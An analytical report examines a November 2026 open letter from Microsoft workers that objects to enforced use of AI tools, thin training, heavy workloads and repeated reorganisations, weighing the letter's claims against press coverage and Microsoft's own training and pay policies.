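# Microsoft's push for staff to use AI and the workload complaints in the employee letter of November 2026

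## What does the letter say about AI tools and workload?

In November 2026, the press reported an open letter from a group of current and former Microsoft employees, who sign as "concerned Microsoft workers". They complain that the company pushes staff to use AI tools with little training and for no clear reason beyond speed. They say this is happening while workloads are heavy and the company keeps reorganising.

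Microsoft sells its AI assistants under the name Copilot. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code, and Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts, summarises and searches for office workers inside programs such as Word and Outlook. An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, such as writing code, testing it and fixing what fails. Cowork is an agent inside the Microsoft 365 programs, and agents do most of the work of building it. In *Microsoft’s 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella’s template for a company*, Arshad (2026) reports that the team has only eleven developers, who direct the agents, and that Nadella, the chief executive, has held it up as a model for other teams.

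The staff who complain therefore use products their employer sells. Microsoft says its internal IT organisation, Microsoft Digital, is embracing Microsoft 365 Copilot along with the rest of the company. In *The latest in our company transformation*, a Microsoft post about the job cuts of July 2026, management argued that customers count on the company to help them through the shift to AI, and that it cannot do this well unless its own staff go through the same shift. Microsoft thus has a commercial interest in its staff using the tools heavily, beyond any time the tools save. A firm that bought the same tools from outside would have less reason to care whether each employee used them.

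### The letter and its signatories

The New York Times reported the letter on 6 November 2026, and other outlets followed within days. It is less clear when the workers wrote it. According to Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026), the Times found that the letter began circulating inside Microsoft before 26 October, when the company offered about 60,000 employees in four countries a payment to leave (the voluntary exit offer). Quandt's *Microsoft-Mitarbeiter rebellieren* (2026), an article for the German technology site WinFuture, gives the same order of events. Neither article gives a more exact date. If this order is right, the letter was not a reaction to the exit offer, and the reorganisations it describes must have come before the offer.

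Who is behind the letter is also only partly known. Kanchwala writes in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*, a 9 November article for India's Free Press Journal, that the group is open to full-time staff, vendors, interns and contractors, and to employees of subsidiaries such as LinkedIn, the professional network, and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An intern, a LinkedIn employee and a contractor on a Windows team may work under different rules about AI, so a complaint that fits one may not fit the others.

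Neither Kanchwala nor Sakshi Post gives a count of signatures, and Quandt says only "eine Vielzahl" (a large number), which could mean a few hundred or several thousand. Even an exact count would be hard to turn into a share of Microsoft's 223,000 employees, because the group is open to contractors and vendors and includes former employees, none of whom are part of that total.

The press accounts also rely on one another. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026), an article on the games-industry site Vertical Slice, links to the online form that hosts the letter and quotes some of its wording, but credits the Times with revealing it. Sakshi Post relies on the Times for the letter's history, and Quandt cites both the Times and the Times of India. Neither Sakshi Post nor Quandt names an employee or mentions how many the Times interviewed, so they add no testimony beyond that of the signatories.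 Their agreement is some reason to trust the summary of the letter, but it doesn't make the complaints more credible.

### The workplace complaints

The signatories write that working at Microsoft has become "joyless and demoralizing" for many employees. Kanchwala and Quandt both report that the letter limits the claim to many employees, while Sakshi Post quotes the sentence without that limit. The signatories place the decline in the period when Microsoft increased its investment in AI, but that timing could be right even if job cuts, for example, had caused most of the decline. Kerr quotes a sentence from the letter that does name a cause: "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse." That sentence does not mention workload, which the letter also complains about.

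The signatories use "enforced" to mean that the company pushes staff to use AI across almost every part of their jobs. Press accounts describe the push differently. Sakshi Post writes of growing pressure to bring AI tools into daily work, though its next sentence describes workers as "encouraged" to use them. Quandt writes of massive pressure and reports that management ties bonuses and possible penalties to AI use. An AI-use expectation (any instruction, review criterion or reward that makes using AI tools part of an employee's job) can be as mild as a manager's suggestion or as serious as a criterion in the yearly review. The word "enforced" suggests the serious end, as does the letter's demand that Microsoft stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands. That demand would make little sense if the signatories had only encouragement in mind. Still, neither Quandt nor Kanchwala describes a case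 in which an employee lost a bonus or received a reprimand for using AI too little.

The breadth of the expectation to use AI is arguably a separate grievance. A programmer may find an assistant useful for writing tests but not for planning or for messages to colleagues. If the expectation covers nearly the whole job, the programmer has little room to decide where the tool helps.

The signatories complain that staff must take up these tools "often with little training", in Kanchwala's paraphrase. Sakshi Post reports that they say they lack adequate training or support, and Quandt, writing in German, reports a lack of in-depth training. A company could answer the first version by counting courses and attendees. That would not answer the other two, since an employee may sit through several introductory sessions and still not know how to use an agent safely on a large body of existing code.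 The word "often" also limits the complaint, since the signatories do not claim, at least as Kanchwala and Sakshi Post report them, that nobody received proper training.

The signatories add that they hear no explanation for all this beyond speed. Quandt renders the point with some scorn, as the usual talk about greater efficiency and speed, and Kerr quotes the phrase "speed-at-all-costs" for the policy that they want the company to rethink. Read literally, the complaint is too strong, because the July post gave a different reason, that Microsoft cannot guide its customers through a change it has not made itself. But that is a reason for the company as a whole to use AI, and it doesn't explain why a given team should use a given tool for a given task. The complaint is more plausible if it is about the lack of that explanation, though the press accounts do not make clear whether the signatories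 meant this.

The letter addresses workload most directly when it describes what Kanchwala calls a costly cycle, in which staff spend time learning new tools, then fixing the poor output the tools produce, and finally rolling back features that do not work well. Any new tool takes time to learn, but this burden should fade with practice unless the tools keep changing or the company keeps replacing them. Repair work grows with use, because it recurs with every faulty piece of output. Rollbacks are rarer, but each may cancel weeks of work by several people.

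Two details of the cycle remain unclear. The first is whether the complaint is only about code. Quandt writes of developers who constantly clean up inferior AI code, whereas Kanchwala writes of AI output in general and Sakshi Post of inaccurate AI-generated content. The broader descriptions would also cover, for example, a finance employee who corrects a faulty summary, and Quandt does add that the criticism is not confined to development work. The second unclear detail is what kind of features the teams roll back. They may be ordinary features whose code an AI tool wrote badly, which would count against the tools as a way of working. Or they may be AI features that Microsoft added to its products and customers did not like, which would count against its product decisions, however the code was written.

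The press accounts give no hours or output figures from the letter that would show whether the cycle increases work overall. Someone who spends an hour repairing a draft that saved three hours is still two hours ahead. The tools raise the workload only if learning, repair and rollback take more time than the tools save, or if managers raise their expectations by more than the tools deliver. Sakshi Post is fairly cautious, reporting that the signatories argue the tools can "sometimes" create additional work.

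Heavy workloads are a separate complaint in the letter, and the accounts disagree on how they relate to AI. Sakshi Post reports that the employees allege the emphasis on AI has contributed to heavier workloads. Kanchwala instead lists heavy workloads beside the AI investments, as another reason the signatories give for low morale. Kanchwala's reading claims less and fits better with the sentence Kerr quotes, in which the signatories say that enforced adoption damages morale, work and products but don't mention the amount of work. It also allows for causes that have little to do with the tools, such as having fewer colleagues to share the same tasks. The accounts also differ slightly in that Kanchwala calls workloads "heavy", while Quandt and Sakshi Post describe a rise. Only a rise could be an effect of something Microsoft has changed since it began to push AI.

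The accounts give less detail about the reorganisations. The signatories say they are repeated, and Quandt describes them as coming again and again, but none of the accounts gives a number or names the teams affected. Outsiders can still check this complaint most easily, because large reorganisations leave announcements and dates, though their effect on the people who stay is harder to observe.

The last workplace complaint is fear of replacement. According to Quandt, worry is spreading among employees that the company might cut their jobs in favour of AI. They may fear tools whose work they constantly have to repair because they expect the tools to improve, or because they think management will cut jobs based on what it hopes AI can do. Arshad reports that when an interviewer later asked Nadella whether the buyouts might give way to AI-driven layoffs, he said he could not promise that everything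 would stay the same. He also said that he wanted the company's roughly 200,000 people to flourish, though "configured in different ways".

### Evidence and demands

The letter also covers the safety of Microsoft's AI products, its data centres, its contracts with the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military, its climate promises, and what the signatories call circular investments among a few AI firms. Kanchwala reports that the signatories cite Microsoft's own research on AI agents and internal planning papers to support their concerns about product safety. Kanchwala, Quandt and Sakshi Post mention no comparable document, survey or measurement to support the workplace complaints, which in their accounts rest on the signatories' own statements.

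The employees' testimony is better evidence for some complaints than for others. They know first-hand whether anyone trained them, what reason their manager gave and whether they fear for their jobs, so their testimony is good evidence about themselves on these points. They are less able to judge whether AI takes more time than it saves, because they notice an hour spent fixing its output more easily than work it made unnecessary. Even a long list of signatures would not show how common these experiences are among all employees, because people with a grievance are more likely to sign.

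The signatories group what they want from Microsoft under three headings, which Kanchwala reports:

- AI only with "worker input and protections";
- AI only where local communities have safeguards too;
- no sacrifice of the company's environmental commitments for the sake of AI.

The letter's workplace requests come under its first heading. The signatories want Microsoft to involve employees in decisions about how it builds and uses AI, and to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands. Neither request would ban the tools or limit voluntary use, and employees who did not find Copilot helpful could stop using it without harming their bonuses or reviews.

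The demands only loosely match the complaints. Kanchwala, Sakshi Post and Quandt report no specific demands for more training, lighter workloads or an end to the reorganisations, although "protections" is broad enough that it might cover some of these. The omission makes more sense if the signatories see lack of control as the underlying problem. Staff who could decline a tool would have less to learn and less to fix, and staff with a say in how the company adopts AI could ask for training themselves. But a say over AI would not by itself give them any influence over reorganisations.

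## How did using AI become an expectation for Microsoft staff?

The signatories want Microsoft to stop tying AI use to rewards or reprimands. How closely Microsoft ties them seems to depend on the division and often on the manager. Microsoft encouraged all its staff to use AI and set company-wide usage targets, but the clearest instruction to judge people on their AI use came from the head of one division in June 2025. In 2026 the company changed its pay rules, and some of the changes gave managers more freedom to act on their own opinion of an employee, which can include their opinion of the employee's AI use.

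### Early targets and the June 2025 memo

Microsoft began by encouraging its staff to use AI. According to its account of introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot to employees, the first goal was only to get as many of them as possible to try the tool. Microsoft set this goal through OKRs (objectives and key results), a management method that pairs an aim with a number for judging progress. The number it chose was monthly active usage, which counts everyone who uses the tool at least once in a month. It set new key metrics every six months, and the later ones were more detailed because opening a tool once a month is weak evidence that someone works with it.

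These targets measured the rollout across the whole company rather than each employee's use. An employee who never opened Copilot lowered the total slightly, but nobody had to identify them. A manager whose group lagged would still have had a reason to press people harder.

Julia Liuson, president of the Microsoft division that builds tools for programmers, went further in June 2025, when she emailed managers about how to assess their staff. Business Insider obtained the email, and other outlets took up its report within days. Carey (2025), in *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage*, quotes the main passage. Liuson wrote that "using AI is no longer optional" and called it core to every role and every level. She compared it to collaboration, data-driven thinking and effective communication, and asked managers to make AI part of their "holistic reflections on an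 individual's performance and impact". In the same month, Microsoft first ran Camp AIR, its three-week AI training programme, for engineers.

Liuson was asking managers for a judgement rather than a score. Her comparison suggests that they should assess AI use as they already assess collaboration, without counting meetings. Press accounts differ on what managers were to judge. Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, writes of time spent using AI tools, while Carey writes of how effectively employees use them. HR Grapevine's *'No longer optional'*, an article for personnel managers, refers to the scope of the use and its impact. A programmer who solves a hard problem with one good prompt would rate poorly on time but well on effectiveness. Liuson's own words, at least in the passage that Carey quotes, fit Carey's version best, since she mentions performance and impact but not hours.

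The phrase about every role and every level also sounds broader than Liuson's authority. She ran one division, and salespeople and Xbox designers did not report to her. Some coverage omitted this limit. UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025), a feature based on the personnel magazine's interviews with managers, consultants and lawyers, describes the email as Microsoft's move to mandate AI at work.

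Microsoft reportedly considered a formal metric for AI use, but none of these accounts establishes that any team later adopted one. HR Grapevine and UNLEASH both report that the company was considering a metric for performance reviews in the next fiscal year, which began on 1 July 2025, only days after the news broke. According to Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), only some teams were considering usage metrics. Claude, an AI model, wrote that page when Jukka Niiranen prompted it to check the letter's claims against press reports, so the page is a second-hand source. On this point, however, it fits with what a Microsoft spokesperson told Carey's outlet, UC Today, which was that the company was encouraging AI adoption everywhere but that there was "no formal review of an employee's AI usage".

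Liuson named no penalty in the passages the press quoted. HR Grapevine warned that staff who avoided the tools could face smaller bonuses and slower careers, but only if a metric became a fixed part of the review. But the risk probably existed as soon as managers read the email, because a manager who thinks poorly of someone's attitude to AI can give them a lower rating even without a metric.

Business Insider's sources linked the policy to low use of Copilot among Microsoft staff, which Carey calls "sluggish". Carey also points to competition from Cursor, another company's AI coding assistant. According to a Barclays note drawing on business spending data from Ramp, Cursor seemed to have overtaken GitHub Copilot among some groups of developers.

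Of the two motives, raising Copilot use explains the instruction less well. Microsoft let teams try Cursor and a similar tool called Replit if they met certain security rules, and Davis reports that managers were to count competitors' tools as well as Microsoft's own. A programmer who worked only in Cursor would therefore have met Liuson's expectation without using Copilot. The instruction makes more sense if the division wanted the people who build coding tools to know from daily use what good ones can do, including those made by rivals.

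### After the memo

A month later, on 24 July, Nadella sent all staff a memo, published as *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), in which he tried to explain why a thriving company had laid people off. *Satya Nadella on the 'enigma of success' in the age of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists the three business priorities he set: security, quality and AI transformation. Nadella also urged employees to keep a "growth mindset", meaning roughly a readiness to learn and adapt. These priorities were too general to be much use to a manager rating one person. But Microsoft had cut about 9,000 jobs that month, and some of the remaining employees may well have read "AI transformation" as a condition of keeping their jobs.

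Executives also gave public figures for how much of Microsoft's code AI writes. HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*, another article for personnel managers, attributes to Nadella an estimate of about 30% in 2025. Individual teams have since gone well beyond that, including the eleven developers of Cowork. A programmer who hears such a figure from the chief executive learns what he regards as normal, even though it is not a target and leaves out the time people spent checking the code.

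Microsoft also became better able to measure AI use at about the same time. On 2 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) told customers that its Copilot dashboard would soon let them compare Copilot use between groups in their organisation and with similar companies. Microsoft sells this dashboard, but also lists it among the tools it uses to track its own rollout. If Microsoft compares its own divisions this way, the head of a group with low Copilot use would be the first to feel pressure, and could then pass it on to staff.

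In April 2026 Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, changed the pay rules for the whole company in the memo that announced the voluntary retirement programme, a buyout for long-serving US staff. HCAMag reports that managers no longer have to tie stock awards (company shares that employees receive as part of their yearly pay) to cash bonuses, and now choose among five pay options in the annual review instead of nine. Accounts of the purpose differ slightly. HCAMag writes that the change lets managers reward high performers, whereas TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees* mentions stock for long-term contributors. HCAMag also expects that the high performers will increasingly be people who work well with AI, but it does not attribute this forecast to Coleman and reports no AI-use criterion in her rules.

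Coleman wrote to all staff again in July 2026, in the Microsoft post about the job cuts. She argued that staff must make the same shift as customers and warned that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes. This comes close to an expectation for everybody, but it is too general for an employee to tell from the argument alone how much AI use would be enough.

Microsoft made more changes to reviews that summer. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *‘Retired’* that the company had adopted a simpler five-level rating system and wanted managers to distinguish more sharply between employees. The five levels may be the same scale as the five pay options from April. Microsoft also told managers to reduce the number of people in higher-level engineering posts, which leaves fewer places for employees hoping for promotion.

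Microsoft also retired Perspectives, a tool employees had used since 2018 to request written feedback from colleagues. The personnel department said staff and managers found feedback more useful in ongoing conversations. That may be true, but both the employee and the manager could read the Perspectives comments. Without them, an employee whose manager says they experiment too little has less written evidence to dispute it.

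Some parts of the company have added their own rules. *LinkedIn changes employee bonuses for 2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported in October that LinkedIn will base bonuses entirely on individual performance from 2027, rather than only partly. In a November memo, Arun Ulagaratchagan, who heads the Azure cloud division, outlined changes to pay and reviews there, which Business Today summarised as *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* (2026) and linked to growing competition in AI. Business Today reported the memo two weeks after the letter became public, so the signatories are unlikely to have had it in mind. Both changes make a manager's assessment matter more, but they amount to rules about AI use only where managers count it as part of performance.

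These measures fall short of a company-wide mandate, if a mandate means that every employee must use AI or face a stated consequence. Across the company, Microsoft relied on encouragement, adoption targets and general statements from senior leaders. Liuson's instruction was much firmer, but it covered only her division. Other divisions may have issued similar instructions that the press did not report. Still, Arshad reports that Nadella said as late as November 2026 that not every team had "got the memo" on AI, which suggests that Microsoft was not yet enforcing one rule everywhere. The signatories' phrase "enforced adoption", which Kerr quotes, therefore describes the developer division better than Microsoft as a whole.

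### From a manager's opinion to an employee's pay

An expectation about AI can affect an employee's pay even if no pay rule mentions AI. Once a year, the manager reviews the employee's work, decides on a rating and chooses among pay options, which affects the cash bonus and the stock award. Until April 2026 the two moved together, so a weak review lowered both. Since then, managers have been able to reduce the stock award without changing the bonus, which may make it easier to penalise a single shortcoming.

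Managers also have to stay within a budget. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 Kathleen Hogan, then chief people officer, told managers that fewer employees could receive exceptional rewards and more would have to be in the middle of the range. In a separate email, Nadella wrote that the company would not "overfund" bonuses and stock awards as it had the year before.

A tight budget can make a minor criterion important. Suppose two programmers deliver equally good work, but only one has tried the new agents. A manager with enough money can reward both, but one with a single high award left may give it to the programmer who tried the agents, even if AI use counts for little in principle. Microsoft wants sharper distinctions between employees, which makes such choices more common.

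According to Vibes, The New York Times saw a memo about an employee whose stock award Microsoft had reduced, partly because the employee had not consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI.

AI was only one element of this case. The employee also had to show speed, the experiments could involve things other than AI, and the memo gave further reasons for the reduction, so the award might have shrunk anyway. A single memo also can't show how often managers do this, and the Times's other evidence, from six anonymous employees and reactions at staff meetings, is too limited to establish it.

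The case still matters because it is documentary evidence of a consequence that the letter's critics might otherwise dismiss as a rumour. It is also compatible with the spokesperson's 2025 statement, since a manager can mark someone down for reluctance to try the tools even if Microsoft has no formal review of AI usage. This may be worse for employees than a metric, because they can see and correct a usage count, whereas "willingness to experiment" is largely a matter of the manager's opinion.

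However, Business Insider found no meaningful link between heavy AI use and bonuses, raises or promotions among a larger group of Microsoft employees. These employees share their pay details in an internal spreadsheet, which now has a column for the monthly cost of their AI use. The Next Web's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) reports about 350 entries, with a median of roughly $300 over 28 days and a maximum of $28,000.

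If Microsoft paid people for the volume of their AI use, a link between use and pay should probably have appeared. But the entries come from fewer than two in a thousand employees, who chose to take part and reported their own figures. People who hardly use AI also have little reason to fill in a column about its cost. The spreadsheet is therefore a better test of whether very heavy users earn more than moderate users than of whether those who refuse AI earn less. Managers may expect a certain minimum and ignore any use beyond it, which would explain both the reduced stock award and the lack of a link.

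### Counting use or judging results

Microsoft's early targets measured how much staff used AI rather than what they got done with it. In her email, Liuson combined the two by asking managers to consider AI use as part of a person's performance and impact.

AI use can be counted easily and immediately, while results take longer to appear and may even get worse while people learn. A programmer who spends two weeks learning to direct an agent will probably finish less in those weeks, so a manager who looks only at output would discourage the learning. Another argument for expecting everyone to use AI is coordination. Siobhan Savage, who runs the software company Reejig, told UNLEASH that companies that leave AI optional end up with fragmentation instead of transformation. For example, a team can't easily redesign its testing process if half of its members use agents and the other half test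 by hand.

But people can raise a usage count without doing anything useful. David Murray of the software company Confirm warned in the same feature that measuring usage before people have confidence in the tools produces "performance theater". He had seen teams reward the loudest adopters and overlook quieter colleagues who did more to change the work. Kate Kurdziej, a consultant, thought this show of compliance could even lower productivity. The spreadsheet illustrates the problem, because an employee who spends $28,000 on AI in four weeks would come first in any ranking by use, whether the money paid for a finished product or for an agent that made no progress.

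These objections are strongest when a usage figure determines an individual's pay. They are weaker when a company uses the total to check whether a rollout is working, because an employee then gains little by inflating the number. For the same reason, it matters whether the company collects figures for groups or for individuals. The Next Web mentions a Microsoft tool that tracks individual employees, and notes that the company would need a works agreement, a contract with the staff's elected council, before using it in Germany.

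If employees are judged by results, they can choose how to do the work. HR Grapevine asks whether an employer can justify paying one person less than another for completing a task without AI, and an employer using this approach would not do so. Poor AI output would also count against the person who delivered it, whereas under a usage count that person gets credit for the prompt and the work of fixing the output is ignored. But results are hard to compare, because one programmer's task may be far more difficult than another's and several people usually share the credit for a finished feature. A manager also can't easily tell how much of a good result came from AI.

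Some employers look for something in between. New York Life, an insurance company, has given every employee an AI goal that has no fixed weight but can influence the final rating, its head of talent management told UNLEASH. This resembles what Liuson asked for, except that New York Life made it an explicit goal for all staff. The cybersecurity firm Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives no credit for the time they save with it, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). There is a good case for leaving out saved time, because it is hard to verify and worth little to the company until someone does something useful with it.

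Linking pay to AI use also raises concerns about fairness. Jemma Fairclough-Haynes, who runs an employment law firm, told UNLEASH that a company which withholds bonuses from people who don't use AI might be discriminating by age, if older staff find the tools harder to learn. She added that the law might protect an employee who refuses on environmental grounds, much as it protects ethical vegans. The strength of such claims would depend on the country. Ella Bond, an employment solicitor, said more generally that employees have had different exposure to AI and learn at different paces. Some supporters of mandates partly agree. Kathi Enderes of the Josh Bersin Company, a research firm, believed that Microsoft was ready to demand AI use but that most organisations were not, because they had not yet prepared their staff.

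Results are the better basis for individual pay, provided that the company sets its targets by what the tools deliver. If management assumes that AI doubles a programmer's speed and sets deadlines accordingly, the programmer has to use AI whether or not anyone tracks it, and has to work longer if the assumption is wrong. Even if Microsoft granted the signatories' request and removed AI use from every review, that programmer would still be under pressure.

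## What training did staff get, and how fast did the tools change?

Microsoft offered its staff a good deal of AI training, but that alone does not answer the complaint, which Kanchwala paraphrases as saying that they "often" get little. The most thorough programme, Camp AIR, had about 70 participants in its first round, and no later headcount seems to be public. Much of the rest is shorter courses and events that employees have to fit around their work. Some of the tools also changed within months, so staff had to keep learning.

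### Camp AIR

*Behind Microsoft's efforts to push AI adoption* (Jones, 2026) gives the fullest account of the programme. In June 2025 about 70 people from Microsoft's engineering teams stopped their normal work for a week and met in person. They discussed how they worked, where the work got stuck and what a team organised around AI would look like. They also talked about what Jones calls a professional identity crisis among developers, who used to write code and now manage the agents that write it.

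For the next two weeks, participants returned to their normal jobs but deliberately worked more slowly so that they could practise and form new habits. They attended virtual sessions on Microsoft's own AI tools and on building custom agents, and took part in a hackathon. Katy George, the company's head of workforce transformation, told Jones that participants "come away as real evangelists". This is an executive's impression of their enthusiasm, and Jones does not report any measurement of whether they gained new skills.

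Still, the design is a good answer to the letter's complaint of too little training. Employees who went through all three weeks had time away from their work, instruction on particular tools and permission to be slow for a while.

Far less is known about how many employees had attended Camp AIR by autumn 2026, when the letter was circulating. Microsoft began extending the programme to human resources staff in January 2026 and planned to take it to the entire company, but Jones gives neither a headcount for the second round nor a completion date. The only available figure is about 70 participants, roughly three in every 10,000 of the 223,000 employees that Arshad reports. The true total must be higher, because it includes the human resources staff and perhaps further groups of engineers. But even 10,000 participants would be fewer than one in twenty employees, so the typical employee would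 still not have attended.

The timing also supports the signatories. In the same month that the first 70 engineers went to camp, Liuson told her managers that using AI was no longer optional. Most of those managers' staff presumably faced that expectation before they had a chance to attend.

Human resources was the next department to receive Camp AIR, and Coleman soon reorganised it. HR Brew's *Microsoft announces significant HR changes, focused on AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she moved the learning and skilling team into a new Workforce Acceleration team, which also handles workforce planning and moves between jobs inside the company. She argued that a single leader could "test and learn faster" and then expand whatever worked. The change may have made it easier to spread the camp. It also suggests that, nine months after the first round, Microsoft was still working out which kinds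 of training to expand.

### Courses, events and champions

Training from Microsoft Digital, the internal IT organisation, was open to many more employees. It began with Camp Copilot, a virtual event where colleagues taught one another, followed by Copilot Expo, a larger and more formal programme with role-specific sessions. By April 2026, Microsoft Digital had used the lessons from both to create Agent Launchpad, a six-module course (Microsoft, 2026).

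The first three modules of Agent Launchpad explain what agents are and how to use existing ones. Employees who want to build their own can continue with a module on building without code, another on a tool that requires some coding, and a final one in which they show what they have made. Staff can attend live sessions or work through the material alone. The first module is mostly about attitude. It presents a way of working in which people define the outcome and agents decide how to reach it, and it addresses common worries about AI. Microsoft thinks this module may be the most important part of the course, but it is unlikely to help much with checking an agent's work.

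Microsoft reports that "thousands" of employees attended Agent Launchpad in person and that others took it online, but it gives no exact numbers. A thousand people is less than half a percent of the workforce, and the total may count people who came to several sessions more than once. The company also reports high satisfaction and a rise in weekly use of agents, again without figures. Cadie Kneip, a programme manager at Microsoft Digital, said that the team had meant the course as a pilot and had not promoted it heavily. Thousands of people evidently wanted the training enough to find it anyway, though many others may never have heard of it.

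Some courses are much older than the letter. Microsoft (2023) described AI certifications for IT staff at Microsoft Digital about two years before Liuson's email, and updated the description in December 2025. Microsoft delivers the curriculum's basic, intermediate and advanced paths through Viva Learning, its platform for staff courses. IT staff therefore had structured material early, but we can infer little from this about what designers or salespeople received.

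Microsoft's *10 Best Practices to Accelerate Your Employees’ AI Skills*, an undated guide for customers, includes a frank account of AI training in marketing and sales. Stephenie Hanschka, a marketing director, recalls that her colleagues were told to "start doing AI" but that "no one knew what that meant". Her account closely matches the letter's complaint, even though the guide is meant to promote the company. The marketing organisation responded with a website of resources, a library of prompts for different jobs and a set of courses. Most of the courses take less than 30 minutes, and some less than ten, to fit into busy schedules.

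Several teams were producing AI courses at once, which left sales staff with too much material, and those with little time for training could not tell where to start. Microsoft then created "Flight Plans", which combine online courses for a particular role with live workshops and short updates. In a survey, nearly 90% of those who completed one said they felt more confident explaining or demonstrating Microsoft's AI to customers. But a seller can demonstrate Copilot well without knowing how to use it for a sales forecast, so this is weak evidence about the training the letter refers to.

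Microsoft also mentions "dedicated learning time" for engineers, which sounds like what the signatories say is missing. The company does not say how many hours this is or how many engineers get it.

Elsewhere Microsoft describes AI learning as part of everyday work, in which people use the tools on real tasks, take up training opportunities and help colleagues. Its examples include Melody Chen, a senior finance manager. This description helps explain how the company and the signatories can disagree without either being dishonest. Someone who spends a month working out how to use an agent on a live project is learning by Microsoft's definition, but may well feel they have had no training at all if nobody has reduced the rest of their work.

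Microsoft does not look negligent compared with other employers. Jones notes that few companies take people off work for a week to learn AI. The bank Citi requires the 180,000 employees with access to its AI tools to complete a 30-minute module on writing prompts, and about 4,000 have volunteered as champions who encourage their colleagues. Microsoft has a similar group, the Copilot Champs Community, whose members gave feedback on the design of Agent Launchpad. Microsoft offers much deeper training than Citi's module, but it is unclear how many employees that training reaches. The comparison also leaves out how much each employer expects its staff to do with AI, and the signatories say Microsoft expects them to use it in almost every part of their jobs.

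### Why staff need time as well as courses

Jones argues that employers have to give people time to form new habits and must expect slower work while they do. The first of the ten recommendations in Microsoft's guide is likewise to give employees time and tools to explore AI. Microsoft also warns in the guide that people who have learned a new skill often go back to familiar routines. A half-hour course can show a programmer what an agent does, but before relying on the agent, the programmer has to try it on real code, see where it fails and learn which parts of its output need checking.

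Participants spent two of Camp AIR's three weeks in their normal jobs, so the camp was largely on-the-job training. The important difference from ordinary work was the slower pace. An employee whose deadlines stay the same has to learn in the evening, rush other work or postpone the course. Learning in the evening or rushing other work adds to the workload, which connects two complaints that the letter makes separately.

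Giving every Microsoft employee a protected week away would take 223,000 working weeks, or more than 4,000 years of one person's work, not counting the two slower weeks that follow. A short online course costs little more to provide to 100,000 people than to 1,000, apart from the time they spend watching it. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to offer short courses to everyone and keep the longer programme for a few.

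Access may then depend heavily on the manager. A manager with a product release in three weeks will be more reluctant to let half the team leave for a camp than one with a quieter schedule. Two employees with the same job title could therefore get very different amounts of training, even though both can open the same course catalogue. Vendors and interns may be worse off, since it is unclear from Microsoft's accounts whether they can attend.

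Neil Dhar, a consulting executive at IBM, told Jones that employees are also responsible for learning what they need. That is more reasonable for someone with a few free hours a week than for people with workloads as heavy as the signatories describe. Jones lists a general lack of free time among the main obstacles to using AI at work.

### Tools issued and withdrawn

Even good training loses some of its value when the tools change. Kevin Wooldridge, a senior director at Microsoft Digital, said his team was "only slightly ahead of our employees" and described its work as a "hamster wheel" of writing, teaching and revising. His colleague Stephan Kerametlian said staff were being "bombarded" with information about agents, many of which were already in use. The team therefore designed its Agent Launchpad course to rely as little as possible on product documentation that might soon be outdated.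 This keeps the course usable for longer but leaves employees to work out more of the details themselves.

Office staff mostly had new tools to learn. They learned to use Copilot as an assistant that answers prompts, then had to learn to hand whole tasks to agents, and new agents kept appearing. Microsoft also took a tool away from some programmers.

That tool was Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025 Microsoft opened it to its Experiences and Devices division, which makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and the Surface computers. Project managers and designers received access as well as developers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. On 14 May 2026 The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of the division's licences. Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends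 a blunt message to IT workers* gives 30 June as the deadline. Engineers were to move to GitHub Copilot CLI, a version of GitHub Copilot operated by typing commands.

Accounts of why Microsoft cancelled its Claude Code licenses differ in emphasis. Rajesh Jha, who ran the division, wrote in a memo that Claude Code had been important to what the company learned, but that Copilot CLI was a product Microsoft could shape directly with GitHub. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back toward its own* adds that he wanted to adapt Copilot CLI to the company's own code and security requirements. The Verge's unnamed sources said that money also played a part, since the deadline fell on the last day of the fiscal year. The Miami Herald states that Microsoft cancelled the tool because engineers used it too much. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's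 real cost problem*, treats the case as a sign that AI can cost more than employees. All four articles rely on The Verge, so they do not confirm one another. Cost was probably one motive, but there is little evidence that it was the main one.

The episode only partly supports the letter. Jha gave a reason other than speed, which counts against the claim that speed is the only reason staff hear. Many of these engineers reportedly preferred Claude Code to Microsoft's own product, so they were not resisting AI. They had to give up a tool they had chosen and learn the one management picked. This supports the signatories' request for a say in how the company uses AI more than it supports their objection to using AI at all.

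The switch also took up staff time. Staff had Claude Code for about seven months at most, and the deadline came less than seven weeks after the news. Much of what they had learned would still be useful, such as how to divide a task into steps or review an agent's code. But their commands, settings and saved instructions might not carry over, and they would have to learn where the new tool tends to go wrong. If learning a tool properly takes three weeks, as the length of Camp AIR suggests, that is about a tenth of the time the division had Claude Code. Over two years of use, it would have been about 3%. Replacing tools often can therefore make learning a lasting part of the workload, even when each new tool is good.

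But this happened in one division. The available reports do not show how often other parts of Microsoft replaced their tools, or how many people in Experiences and Devices depended on Claude Code.

### Evidence that would settle the complaint

The most useful figure would be the share of employees who had paid time to learn their current tools before their managers began judging how they used them. Microsoft probably has some of the data, since Agent Launchpad awards badges for finishing modules. Completion records would show who took a course but not whether anyone reduced their other work to make time for it, so someone would also have to ask the employees.

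The complaint would be wrong as a general claim if most staff in the divisions with the firmest expectations had several days of practice and lighter duties while they learned, even if the signatories got less. It would be right if most had only short courses on top of a full week's work, however many courses Microsoft offered. The results would need to be separated by division and type of contract, because a company-wide average could hide the difference between a well-trained engineering team and contractors with no training. The easiest figure for Microsoft to publish would be a current headcount for Camp AIR.

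## How did job cuts and reorganisations change the work of those who stayed?

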